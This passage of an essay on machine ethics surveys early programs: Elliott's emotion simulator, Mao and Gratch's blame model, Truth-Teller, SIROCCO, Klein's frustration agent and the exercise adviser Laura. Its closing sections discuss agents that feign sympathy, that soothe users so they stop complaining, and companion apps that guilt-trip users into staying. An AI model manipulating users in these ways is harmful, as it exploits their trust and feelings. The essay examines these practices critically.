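The program can explain Dick's anger by tracing it to the belief that coaches should win at all costs, but it cannot justify that belief. A person might mention the players who had trained all year for this game, and a fan with the opposite standard could weigh that reason and perhaps change his mind. Elliott's agents cannot argue about their standards in this way. They represent principles, as Moor's explicit ethical agents must, but they use them to react to what others have done rather than to work out what they ought to do themselves.

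### Did people recognise the emotions?

By 1997 the agents could express their emotions through about seventy cartoon faces, a synthetic voice and music. Elliott (1997), in *I picked up Catapia and other stories*, tested whether viewers could tell which emotion an agent was meant to have. In the study, 141 students watched clips of about five seconds in which a talking head spoke an ambiguous sentence, such as "I picked up Catapia in Timbuktu". They matched the clips one to one with a list of scenarios. In one, Jack is proud of a collector's item called Catapia. In another, he is gloating because his horse Catapia, which his rival could have bought, has won the Kentucky Derby.

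The students matched 70 per cent of the computer's clips correctly, but only 53 per cent of the clips in which a human actor tried to convey the same scenarios. The lists had four to twelve scenarios, so guessing would have given roughly 8 to 25 per cent. Intonation and music added almost nothing to accuracy. Viewers got 69 per cent right with the face alone, 71 per cent with the voice's intonation added and 70 per cent with music as well. Three quarters of them still thought the music very helpful, and it made them more confident.

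Elliott warns against concluding that computers express emotion better than people. He used only one actor, without professional lighting or editing, and simple cartoon faces may be easier to tell apart. The test also bypassed the part of the Affective Reasoner that matters most here, because the computer received the name of the emotion along with the sentence and did not have to work out what Jack would feel from his goals and standards. The result shows that people can often recognise gloating on an artificial face, but it is not evidence that the program would have displayed gloating on the right occasions, still less that any reproach it expressed was deserved.

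### Working out who is to blame

Reproach is directed at whoever or whatever is held responsible. In the Affective Reasoner, the agent's own pattern for interpreting the situation identifies that target, and the choice can be foolish. In Elliott's example, Tom yells at his car when it fails him. The program can represent that Tom blames the car, but not how the car hindered him.

Wenji Mao and Jonathan Gratch tried to compute blame itself. They began with *The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)* (2003), which presented judgements of blame as one of the foundations of computer models of emotion. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (2012) contains their full model.

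They compare it with an earlier proposal by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which measures responsibility by asking how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on one person. If k is the smallest number of such changes, then

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before a single vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1.

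Suppose two riflemen shoot a prisoner on their captain's order, and either shot would have killed him. The death depends on one rifleman's shot only if the other doesn't fire. That is one change, so each rifleman's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Neither would have fired without the order, so the captain's is 1. These numbers stay the same whether the riflemen volunteered or begged to be excused. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes into account what a person knew beforehand. Mao and Gratch object that this still omits intention and freedom of choice, which most people consider important.

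Their own model comes from attribution theory, the branch of social psychology that studies how people explain one another's behaviour. Causation and coercion determine who is responsible, intention and foreknowledge determine the degree of responsibility, and the severity of the outcome affects the amount of blame. If a captain forces a reluctant rifleman to kill someone, the rifleman causes the death, but some or all of the responsibility passes to the captain.

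The program has to infer these factors from what people do and say. Mao and Gratch applied it to a system for training military teams, in which a lieutenant's troop has to support another unit. The system stores a plan with two options. Sending one squad keeps the troop together, while sending two squads splits and weakens it.

Suppose that the lieutenant orders the sergeant to send two squads. The sergeant replies that this will split the troop and proposes sending one. The lieutenant repeats the order, the sergeant passes it on, and the squad leaders move out. The program could reason as follows:

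1. The squad leaders directly cause the split, but they are obeying the sergeant, who has authority over them. Nothing suggests that they wanted to go, so responsibility moves up to him.
2. The sergeant is obeying the lieutenant. His counter-proposal is evidence that he was unwilling, which makes this coercion, and responsibility moves up again.
3. The lieutenant had another option in the plan and was under no orders, so responsibility stops there.
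4. The sergeant's warning shows that he knew what would happen. The program assumes that people understand what others tell them, so the lieutenant knew too.
5. The order shows that the lieutenant intended to send two squads. It doesn't show an intention to split the troop, which may have been an unwanted side effect.

The lieutenant therefore gets the blame, though less than an officer who wanted the troop split would. If the lieutenant says only "Support the other unit" and the sergeant decides to send two squads, the program can assign responsibility to the sergeant instead. It can do this because Mao and Gratch distinguish coercion to act from coercion to bring about a particular result. The sergeant is still under orders to act, but the order does not force this outcome, because he could send one squad.

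Mao and Gratch (2006) compared the model's answers with those of human judges and reported that its conclusions and intermediate inferences generally agreed with people's responses, though the results also suggested refinements. In 2012 they claimed that the model predicts human judgements and makes the inferences that most people make. These comparisons are better evidence than Elliott's study because they test the model's reasoning as well as its output.

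The model is meant to reproduce the judgements people actually make, so agreement with people is the right test for it. Those judgements may be unfair. Mao and Gratch note that people often judge an act differently depending on how badly it turned out, whereas Kant wanted the same standard of responsibility whatever the severity. A program that copied people perfectly would copy this habit too. The model also leaves out excuses and justifications. If the lieutenant split the troop because the other unit would otherwise have been wiped out, most people would want to consider that before blaming anyone.

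### Objections to the approach

This kind of program is weak at quantifying how intense an emotion is. The Affective Reasoner of 1992 used thresholds, so that a driver who got the usual fifteen per cent tip felt nothing in particular. It arranged possible responses roughly from mild to intense, but made no use of the order. Elliott and Siegle (1993), in *Variables Influencing the Intensity of Simulated Affective States*, proposed variables and functions for computing how strong an emotion should be. Elliott (1997) still conceded in a footnote that the idea of intensity was "underspecified", because a real emotion can have several peaks of different heights and lengths. This difficulty matters a great deal when a program has to act on the emotion, or weigh it against duties as a later system did. It matters less when the program only has to decide whether Tom feels anger or distress, since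 that depends on whether he blames someone.

Other researchers doubted that OCC describes emotions in the most useful way. The psychologist Nico Frijda and his colleague Jaap Swagerman built a program called ACRES around what emotions do for an agent, such as interrupting its current activity when something urgent happens. OCC sorts situations into types and explains much less about urgency. Clore and Ortony (2013), in *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, replied to a related criticism by explaining that appraisals in their theory distinguish emotions from one another but do not trigger them. This makes the theory easier to defend, but programmers who need a causal sequence have to add it themselves. Elliott hoped that a realistic simulation would help to confirm OCC, but it could do so only weakly, because a program built on a rival theory might look just as realistic.

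The most serious objection for ethics is that somebody has to write the standards by hand. Somebody also has to spell out how events affect each character's goals. A person who hates insects understands why it is annoying when a neighbour leaves a screen door open in summer, but Elliott's program needs an explicit statement that the neighbour's act has thwarted the goal of avoiding insects. He designed it so that others could add common-sense reasoning later, which would reduce the labour. In a simulation, handwritten standards are an advantage, because a researcher can swap two of them and see exactly what changes, as Elliott did with his football fans. But a program that reproached real people would need standards that those people had some reason to accept, and better common-sense reasoning would not supply them.

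## Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: comparing moral cases

People who disagree about moral standards often agree about particular cases. Elliott's two football fans disagreed about what a coach should do, but both would probably condemn a coach who bribed the referee. In the 1990s, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh built two programs that start from cases. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth, and SIROCCO searches past engineering ethics decisions for ones relevant to a new problem. Both programs work with explicit moral considerations, which puts them closer to moral reasoning than ELIZA or PARRY. They leave the decision to a person, and they don't model emotions or hold conversations.

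### Reasoning from case to case

Casuistry is the practice of answering a moral question by comparing it with cases whose answers are already clear, which casuists call paradigm cases. If a woman has borrowed a ladder and its owner wants it back, she should return it. If she has borrowed an axe and its owner demands it during a violent quarrel, she should keep it for now. A less clear case is a drunk friend asking her for the car keys he gave her earlier that evening. The keys belong to him, as the ladder belonged to its owner, but he might kill somebody if he gets them, so most people would find this case more like the one with the axe.

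The word "casuistry" still suggests clever excuses, largely because Blaise Pascal ridiculed Jesuit casuists in the 1650s for finding a way to permit almost anything. The philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in a 1988 book, and it became popular in medical ethics. An *Introduction* to teaching ethics with cases describes it as a bottom-up method that relies on practical or tacit wisdom. Tacit wisdom is hard to program because nobody has written it down.

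Some casuists had at least written down a procedure. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, took theirs from the medical ethicist Carson Strong. Applied to the car keys, it has five steps:

1. Identify the principles and duties that apply, such as returning property and preventing harm.
2. List the possible actions: hand over the keys or keep them.
3. Work out how cases of this type can differ in ways that matter morally, such as the owner's state of mind and the danger of the object.
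4. For each action, find a paradigm case that would justify it. The ladder justifies handing over the keys, and the axe justifies keeping them.
5. Decide which paradigm case is closest to the problem.

McLaren and Ashley chose this approach because they regarded ethics, like law, as a "weak analytic domain", where people have to argue for their decisions but cannot prove them. A program can deduce an answer only from a principle that specifies exactly when it applies. "Prevent serious harm" doesn't specify how drunk the friend has to be or how likely an accident has to be. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), McLaren adds that philosophers have never agreed on which ethical theory is best, and that a programmer can implement any of them only by making simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretations.

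Starting from cases avoids having to choose a moral theory. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can agree about the axe for different reasons. But they may disagree about the keys, because the paradigm cases do not determine which similarities matter most. Strong's fifth step requires judging how close the cases are, and a program needs some method for doing this.

### How Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas

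Truth-Teller carries out part of that fifth step. It takes two dilemmas, finds their morally relevant similarities and differences, and prints them as a short essay. It doesn't search for paradigm cases or determine which is closest.

In one of its cases, Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never done the kind of complex legal transaction the client needs. In another, Terry, a Little League baseball coach, discovers halfway through the season that his star player, Sammie, is three months too old, and must decide whether to ignore it.

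Because the program does not read these stories, a person translates each one into a network that records the people in it, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The people include whoever would hear the truth (for Terry, the league authorities) and anyone else the decision would affect. Victor and Terry each have two possible actions. Some cases include another option. For example, Rick, who knows that his father is having an affair, could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell his mother.

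| Action | Victor's reasons | Terry's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | The client's right to information about the service; the client's right to know of his inexperience; avoiding an unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness to the other teams under the rules |
| Keep silent | Money; professional status | A competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

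Some of these reasons are selfish, which McLaren and Ashley included so that the program could distinguish them from unselfish ones. Every reason belongs to a hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. McLaren and Ashley based these four on *Lying*, by the philosopher Sissela Bok. A second hierarchy groups about 80 relationships, such as those between family members or between seller and customer, under broader types such as relationships of high trust.

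Truth-Teller first aligns the two cases by matching their reasons. Victor and Terry have no identical reasons, so the program compares the broader categories higher in its hierarchy. The client's right to know and the rules of baseball both fall under fairness, which gives the two men a shared reason to tell the truth. They also share a reason to stay silent, because Victor's money and status and the team's competitive advantage both fall under producing benefit. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a reason found only in Terry's.

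The program then qualifies the reasons by labelling what makes them stronger or weaker. The client's right to know of Victor's inexperience gets a high rating for trust and duty, because a client depends on a lawyer. Terry's duty of fairness to opposing teams gets an average rating. The other labels are the same for both reasons, which are altruistic, rest on an ethical principle, and have no especially critical consequences. The program concludes that the shared reason of fairness is stronger in Victor's case.

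McLaren and Ashley give the rule behind this conclusion. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It is also stronger if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none of them. This avoids the invented precision of multiplying 0.8 by 0.6, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If one reason involves more trust and the other is less selfish, and their consequences are equally critical, neither is stronger. (Read literally, the rule can also rank each of two reasons above the other, when one has graver consequences and the other involves more trust. The program presumably checks the consequences first.)

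The next step, marshalling, selects the essay's content. Truth-Teller assigns each pair of cases to one of five types, according to whether their reasons match and how critical the consequences are. Victor and Terry share reasons for both actions, so the program classifies their dilemmas as comparable. For this type, it presents the similarities first and then argues which man has the better case for telling the truth. Finally, it converts the selected points into sentences.

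According to the resulting essay, the two men face similar dilemmas, and one could argue that either has the stronger basis for honesty. Victor's client trusts him more than the other teams trust Terry, but Terry would set an example for children, and his team would probably gain little from his silence. Terry's reasons for speaking are all principled and unselfish, while Victor might speak up partly to gain goodwill.

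This comparison is sensible, but it doesn't settle either dilemma, because Truth-Teller compares Victor's reasons for honesty with Terry's rather than with Victor's own reasons for silence. The essay also omits two stored reasons that would have helped the argument for Victor and that a good student would probably mention. Victor's silence might harm the client in some unforeseen way, and honesty would upset Sammie, which counts against speaking only in Terry's case.

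The program changes its approach when it compares Victor with Josh. Josh runs into a man he recognises from the newspaper as a fugitive who has murdered two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks where she lives. Truth-Teller prints that the consequences are "qualitatively different" and that the dilemmas are difficult to compare. It describes the danger to Judy first, then lists Victor's much less critical reasons. It does not argue which man has the better case for honesty.

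McLaren and Ashley programmed Truth-Teller to put a life at stake first, which is a moral position, though one most readers will share. Kant argued that lying is wrong even when a murderer asks where his intended victim is. A Kantian version of the program might have started its essay with the duty to tell the truth.

### Grades from five ethicists

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the essays from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. In the first experiment, the ethicists read 20 essays about randomly selected pairs of cases, plus two written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. They knew a computer had written some essays, but not which or how many. In the second, they read five more essays comparing Victor with five different characters and graded them as a set.

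| Essays | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller about Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One of the human essays got the highest average grades, with 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 for each of the other two qualities. By subtraction, the other human essay must have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, not far above the program's averages. Two of Truth-Teller's essays scored higher than it on all three qualities.

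McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program made mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as people's. That seems fair, but two human essays are too few to show how large the gap was, and their writers did not compare the same pairs of cases as the program. McLaren and Ashley thought a stricter design was premature because they mainly wanted to find out what to improve. They attributed the higher marks in the second experiment partly to the ethicists understanding better what the program was doing. One of the five graders was Carson Strong, who might have been unusually sympathetic to a program based on his method.

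Several of the ethicists wanted the program to generate "what if" questions. A human adviser would want to know, for instance, whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, but Truth-Teller treats the facts it receives as fixed. The ethicists also tended to question the program's matches between abstract reasons. One objected to grouping professional status with financial gain under "producing benefit". Nearly any two reasons match if the category is broad enough, so such a match may not mean much.

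The grades also apply only to the essays. An ethicist can find a comparison reasonable even if it does not help Victor, and the experiments did not test whether readers made better decisions.

### SIROCCO and the engineers' board

Comparing cases helps with a real problem only if someone first finds a suitable past case. McLaren and Ashley turned to engineering, where the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) had been publishing ethics decisions for decades. The society created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven members, all licensed engineers, and has issued more than 650 opinions.

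Suppose the owner of a private school hires an engineer to inspect the roof and makes her promise to keep her findings confidential. The roof is sound, but the owner mentions that the fire alarm is broken and that he won't pay to repair it. The engineer tells nobody. This case is invented, but the board has dealt with similar ones. A code of ethics can require her both to protect the public and to keep her client's secrets, without specifying which duty applies to a broken alarm.

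If the board decided she should have alerted the authorities, its opinion would cite the principle of public safety and connect it to particular facts: she knew about a danger, the owner refused to deal with it, and she kept quiet. The opinion would not rely on the condition of the roof. McLaren calls connecting an abstract principle to the facts of a case "operationalization". As the board decides more cases, engineers learn more about what the principle means in practice, even if nobody ever defines it exactly.

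In logic, an intensional definition states a condition, such as "a prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by itself and 1", while an extensional definition lists the instances. In *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, McLaren (2003) argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define ethical principles by conditions that a program could apply deductively. The board's past decisions instead supply a partial list of instances. McLaren hypothesized that a program could use these instances to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem.

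SIROCCO stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes. McLaren and Ashley intended it to help engineers and students analyse new cases (*Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, 1999). Like Truth-Teller, it can't read an ordinary story. A person has to translate the case into a restricted language, as short statements in chronological order. The statements use fixed lists of people, objects and types of event, and the translator marks the action that raises the ethical question.

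In the school case, the translation would record that the owner hired the engineer, she promised confidentiality, he told her about the alarm, he refused to repair it, and she informed nobody. The last statement describes the conduct in question. Another translator, working from a story in which an engineer "kept quiet" or "failed to notify the fire department", should choose the same type of event from the fixed list. An ordinary word search could miss the similarity.

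SIROCCO then searches its stored cases in two stages. It first does a quick, rough comparison, scoring the cases by how many facts they share with the new one. In the second stage, it takes the highest-scoring cases and tries to match their facts to those of the new case one by one, taking account of who did what and in which order.

The order of events can matter a great deal. An engineer who is sacked after reporting a danger may have been punished for honesty, while one who reports it after being sacked may be seeking revenge. Both cases contain the same events, so the first stage would give them similar scores, but the second can distinguish them. Matching every stored case this carefully would take much longer, so the program does the rough search first.

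Finally, the program uses the links in the matching cases to suggest past decisions and principles from the code that may be relevant. For a new case about an engineer who learns of a gas leak while testing soil, it might suggest the school case and the principles of public safety and confidentiality. The engineer still has to decide whether to report the leak. A retrieved case might even support not reporting it, if the client in that case had promised to fix the problem the same day.

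### What SIROCCO was better than

In an ablation experiment, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version of itself that lacked the operationalization information. He also compared it with a full-text retrieval program. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases better than either. McLaren and Ashley (2000) had already reported, in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, that SIROCCO was more accurate than competing approaches that did not use the board's links.

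The ablation experiment is stronger evidence for McLaren's hypothesis than the comparison with text search, because the two versions of SIROCCO differed only in the information he was testing. SIROCCO outperformed text search, but it used descriptions that people had prepared for it, so some of its advantage may have come from their work.

Neither comparison shows that the board's decisions were right. If the board had consistently put clients' secrets above public safety, a program that learned from the board's opinions would tend to retrieve confidentiality when it should have retrieved safety.

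Even a sound decision can go out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* carries a warning that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code, the law and other regulations have changed. For example, the society's code prohibited engineers from competing on price until the US Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978. SIROCCO could not have inferred this change from the old opinions alone, so a list of past decisions needs somebody to maintain it.

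SIROCCO finds similar cases and Truth-Teller compares them, but Wallach (2007) points out in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that they represent cases differently, so one program cannot simply pass its results to the other. Truth-Teller needs a list of reasons for and against telling the truth, while SIROCCO stores a sequence of events, so somebody would have to translate the cases again.

### The moral work of encoding

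That translation is also where both programs are most open to criticism. The story of Victor is three sentences long and contains nothing about goodwill, professional status or a client's rights. A person identified all six of his reasons and sorted them into reasons for speaking and reasons for silence before Truth-Teller began comparing cases.

Noticing is a large part of moral competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* quotes Aristotle's remark that "judgment depends on perception". A firm belief in a principle against cruelty won't help a man who doesn't see that his joke has humiliated a colleague. Truth-Teller could not notice such things itself. If nobody had entered the example that Terry would set for the children, the program would not have had its first argument for him. If the person encoding Victor's case had labelled the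 possible harm to the client as critical, the essay might have resembled the one about Josh.

Hand encoding also lets researchers adjust a case, perhaps without realising it, until the program gives a sensible answer. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, tried to limit this freedom. Their program, MoralDM, was meant to model findings from psychology experiments on how people make moral decisions, and it used language software to turn the dilemmas from those experiments into formal descriptions. Robots also face the problem of describing a case before reasoning about it. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, by Gordon Briggs of Tufts University, examines the gap between a robot's low-level perception and the inputs that an ethical reasoning program needs.

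The criticism applies more to Truth-Teller than to SIROCCO. In Truth-Teller, the encoder enters the moral reasons, and the program matches them, compares their strength and chooses which to present. The program does reason about moral reasons, but only after a person has identified them. In SIROCCO, the person describing a new case enters events, such as a promise or a refusal to make repairs, and the program finds the relevant principles. An engineer could record that the owner refused to repair the alarm without realising that this makes confidentiality harder to defend, but she would still have to recognise that the alarm belonged in the description.

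McLaren had good reasons not to build a program that judges cases. Besides the lack of an agreed theory, *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* points out that people's moral beliefs vary widely, are not fully understood and are often bound up with religion. A program's verdicts would reflect its programmer's position on these disagreements, whether or not users could see it. An aid can leave the disagreements open. If SIROCCO retrieves an irrelevant case, the engineer can read the board's opinion and ignore the case, whereas a bare verdict would give her nothing to check. The Andersons later moved closer to verdicts with a program that derived a rule from cases experts had judged.

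The encoding problem remains even if the program is only an aid, because somebody still has to describe the case. An experienced engineer who enters every relevant fact may already know most of what SIROCCO will suggest, though it could remind her of a decision she had forgotten. A student needs more help but is more likely to leave out the broken alarm, because the job was to inspect the roof. SIROCCO would then search for cases about roof inspections and confidential reports, without accounting for the danger to the children.

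## Interfaces that respond to frustration and build a relationship

Two MIT programs, a text agent for frustrated computer users and an exercise adviser called Laura, stored no moral reasons or past decisions, unlike Truth-Teller and SIROCCO. Their designers worked out how a considerate listener would respond and wrote the lines in advance, so in Moor's terms the programs were implicit ethical agents at most. Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, argues that builders are responsible for what a system does as long as they give it only a few possible actions and specify when to use each.

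### A game built to annoy its players

Picard (2005) cites a British survey of 1,250 computer users in which three quarters admitted to swearing at their machines. Picard's student Jonathan Klein thought the usual remedy, making better software, neglected the person who was already angry. In *Computer Response to User Frustration*, Klein (1999) adds that designers cannot prevent every cause of frustration, since some users arrive already upset by something else, such as a traffic jam. He tells of a student in despair over the mathematics program MATLAB who typed an expletive and got the reply "Your place or mine?" The joke didn't fix his graph, but it delighted him, and he soon went back to work.

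To test a more deliberate response, Klein, Moon and Picard needed frustrated people. For *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (1999), they recruited 70 people to try what they described as a new Web-based game, with a chance to win $100. Each player spent five minutes guiding a character through a maze to collect treasure. For half the players, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. Klein had programmed these delays to look like Web problems, though the computer wasn't connected to the network. He turned a connection box upside down so that nobody would notice its lights were off. The players who had delays reported more frustration than the others.

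The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires, all equally chatty and about equally long. The first ignored the player's feelings and left no room to report the delays. The second let players report the delays and vent their feelings, but did not respond to what they wrote. The third asked mostly the same questions as the second and added the support agent, which worked in five steps:

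1. It asked how frustrated the player had felt.
2. It reflected the answer back, for example with "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game."
3. It asked whether this was about right. If not, the player could correct it, up to three times.
4. It printed a statement of empathy matched to the reported level, such as a remark that this must feel lousy.
5. It printed a statement of sympathy: "This computer apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience."

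Klein distinguishes the last two steps, empathy and sympathy. Empathy describes what the other person is going through, while sympathy expresses how the listener feels about it. Sympathy is harder to justify from a machine, which has no feelings to express.

The agent relied on the player's own rating of frustration instead of detecting it, then looked up a suitable sentence, which is simpler than what ELIZA did with text. Its correction step was still an advance. Weizenbaum had wanted a successor to ELIZA that would reveal its misunderstandings, and this agent invited the player to point out its own.

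### Did the agent relieve frustration?

Klein did not trust people to report their feelings accurately, so he mainly measured their behaviour. Everyone played the game again, this time without delays. After three minutes they could quit or carry on for up to 20 minutes. Klein had made the game rather dull and offered no prize for continuing, so he expected frustrated people to leave sooner.

Players who had used the support agent played significantly longer than those in either comparison group. Venting had no significant advantage over being ignored, which suggests that the effect came from the agent's replies rather than the chance to complain. Klein and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, emotional arousability or experience with games.

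It is less certain that the agent relieved frustration. Players who had suffered delays played longer overall than those who had not, although Klein expected frustration to shorten play. Klein and colleagues attribute this to a rebound, because the second game was a pleasant surprise after the first. That is plausible, but it means playing time can rise for reasons unrelated to sympathy. The agent also lengthened play among people who had experienced no delays, and its effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. Some players may have felt it was rude to leave straight after an apology. Players' own reports could have helped to decide between these explanations, but they yielded little statistically meaningful data.

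### Laura the exercise adviser

Each player met the frustration agent only once. An assistant that seems charming at first can become unbearable with repeated use, as many users of Microsoft's animated paperclip discovered. Timothy Bickmore therefore built an agent for daily use over a month. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard call it a relational agent, a program designed to build a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user.

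Laura was an animated woman with a synthesized voice who talked with users about exercise for around ten minutes a day. Users chose their replies from menus, so Bickmore could write a response to every possible input and prevent the kind of mistake that ELIZA made with "I am not sick". The program also stored information about users. If a user liked exercising with a friend, Laura could ask about that in a later conversation.

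Bickmore had previously worked on REA, a virtual estate agent that calculated when to make small talk. Its planner treated questions about money as more threatening than remarks about the weather, and could delay a threatening question until it estimated that the user felt close enough to answer. In a test with 31 people, a hidden human operator controlled REA. Small talk increased trust among extroverts but had no effect on introverts. Laura used a simpler method, a fixed series of 30 scripted conversations that phased in friendly behaviour over the first seven.

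To find out whether the friendliness mattered, Bickmore and Picard made two versions of Laura.

| Behaviour | Friendly Laura | Plain Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, for example about school | Daily | None |
| Sympathetic replies about the user's mood | Daily | None |
| References to time apart and the next meeting | Daily | None |
| Humour | Frequent | None |
| Talk about how the relationship is going | Frequent | Minimal |
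| Form of address and politeness | As to a friend | As to a stranger |
| Warm body language, such as appearing to move closer | High | Low |

Both versions of Laura discussed the user's progress, obstacles to exercise and educational material about walking. A third group did not talk to Laura but received the same material, along with pedometers and charts of their progress. In all, 101 people started the trial.

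### What a month with Laura changed

On days 7 and 27, participants filled in a questionnaire that therapists use to measure their working relationship with patients. Bickmore and Picard adapted it for a machine. They added "at least in the best way she can" to the statement that Laura understood the user, so that people who knew she was a program could answer honestly.

| Measure near the end of the month | Plain Laura | Friendly Laura |
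|---|---|---|
| Bond, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura, from 1 to 7 | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura, from 1 to 4 | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye" | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes of activity | 6.25 | 6.22 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, but the difference in exercise was not. Bickmore and Picard conclude that people trusted the friendly Laura more. Their evidence is the bond score, which combines trust with liking, so the trial cannot show how much trust alone rose. The two versions did not differ significantly on the other parts of the questionnaire, which measure whether user and adviser agree about goals and tasks.

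All three groups exercised more during the month and less after it ended. Two weeks later, 63 per cent of those who completed the study were exercising at or below their original level. Bickmore and Picard suggest that the trial may have been too small and too short, or that a stronger bond may not be enough to change what people do.

Many participants had already been active before the trial, so Bickmore and Picard repeated the analysis with about 45 who had not. In the last week, those with either version of Laura got over 30 minutes of activity on 5.66 days, compared with 3.36 for those without her. This suggests that the adviser helped inactive people, though Bickmore and Picard chose this group only after the study had started. The people without Laura also had no daily conversation about their goals, so a plain text program that asked about those goals might have worked as well.

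Most of the people interviewed found the conversations repetitive at some point, and a few said this reduced their motivation to exercise. But when the trial ended, three people who had used the friendly version pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

### Does scripted sympathy deceive?

In *Computers that recognise and respond to user emotion*, Picard and Klein (2002) raised the ethical objection that agents like their own pretend to care, understand and empathise when they have no emotions. This objection is narrower than Weizenbaum's demand that a helper share the patient's experience, because it is about honesty and would apply even if the help worked.

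Klein wanted the system to make clear that it did not really understand, and he warned designers against misrepresenting a computer's abilities. But he also told them to make users feel empathized with, and argued that the listener's actual feelings did not matter. He observed that a client may still feel heard while the therapist's attention drifts to another client. This comparison doesn't help him much, because a client who found out would have reason to feel cheated.

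Bickmore and Picard reply that people seem comfortable with machines that only appear to have emotions. They quote a participant who did not know whether Laura had feelings or cared about her users, but was happy because the program had worked. All the participants knew they would be talking to an animated character. Someone who knows this and enjoys the sympathy anyway is hardly being defrauded, but the reply does not cover a user who believes that Laura really worries about him.

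Cowie rejects the claim that all simulated emotion is deceptive. People do not usually treat signs of emotion as declarations about an inner state. For example, people whistle cheerfully when they are afraid, and nobody accuses a doll or the Mona Lisa of lying. He thinks people object when the signs mislead them about how a system will behave, especially if this affects their choices. When a program shows some of the behavior that goes with caring, users tend to assume that it will show the rest.

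Suppose a user who lives alone tells Laura that he isn't feeling well, and she replies that she is sorry to hear it. He might wrongly conclude that she is sad, which may never matter. But he could be in danger if he concludes that she would alert somebody after he missed three conversations in a row. A notice that Laura is a computer might correct the first belief but not the second, because a computer could easily send an alert, so he also needs to know that Laura won't send one.

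Cowie's account is more useful to designers than the general charge of deception, because they can find out what users expect and correct any mistaken expectations. He recommends involving users in design to identify likely misunderstandings. But his account leaves out the value many people place on being right about whether someone cares about them. A woman who confides in an agent for years, believing it cares about her, has been wrong about something important to her even if it always behaves as she expects.

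### Comfort and bad products

The fuller 2002 article by Klein and colleagues describes the frustration agent as a success because people spent more time with the system that had annoyed them. It also acknowledges that the method could be misused. A company might, for example, find it cheaper to write an apology than to fix its software.

Anger is often useful to customers because it gets them to complain, ask for a refund or switch to something better. Klein lists the loss of this motivation, which he calls "Sapping Needed Wind From Sails", among the possible harms of his approach. He and his colleagues advised designers to remove sources of frustration first and to offer emotional support for whatever remained. This is good advice, but nothing in the agent made designers follow it. A designer could at least pass each complaint to someone able to fix the problem, so that soothing customers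 did not also stop their complaints from getting through.

Cowie proposes that in such cases a system should do nothing that users would object to if they understood what was happening. A customer would probably not mind learning that an apology was meant to calm her down while an engineer repaired the fault, but she would mind learning that it was meant to keep her paying for a product that nobody intended to repair. Both apologies could have the same wording, so people cannot judge whether an apology is ethical from the script alone.

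Recent research on companion chatbots gives another reason not to treat continued use as proof of comfort. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied apps that respond to a user's goodbye by trying to make them feel guilty or hinting that they are about to miss something. Their experiments found that these messages kept people talking longer out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. This shows that a measure like Klein's can go up when people are being treated badly, but it does not overturn his result, because his agent apologised without trying to make anyone feel guilty and its users reported no increase in irritation.

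The same problem arose on a larger scale with Laura, because a trusted adviser can sell things. Bickmore and Picard warn that marketers could use relational agents to persuade people more effectively than advertising does, and that people who relied on an agent for their beliefs and values would be open to manipulation or even control. They suggest educating users about what the agents can do. People still buy from salesmen whose friendliness they know has a motive, so education helps only up to a point.

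They also consider whether agents might replace human relationships, a concern now also reflected in legal duties on companion chatbots. They answer that an agent could strengthen those relationships, for instance by contacting a user's best friend after a bad week at work and arranging an outing. They acknowledge that this would require the agent to share private information. Their trial tested neither possibility, because it did not measure whether people saw more or less of their friends.

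### Consent to emotion sensing

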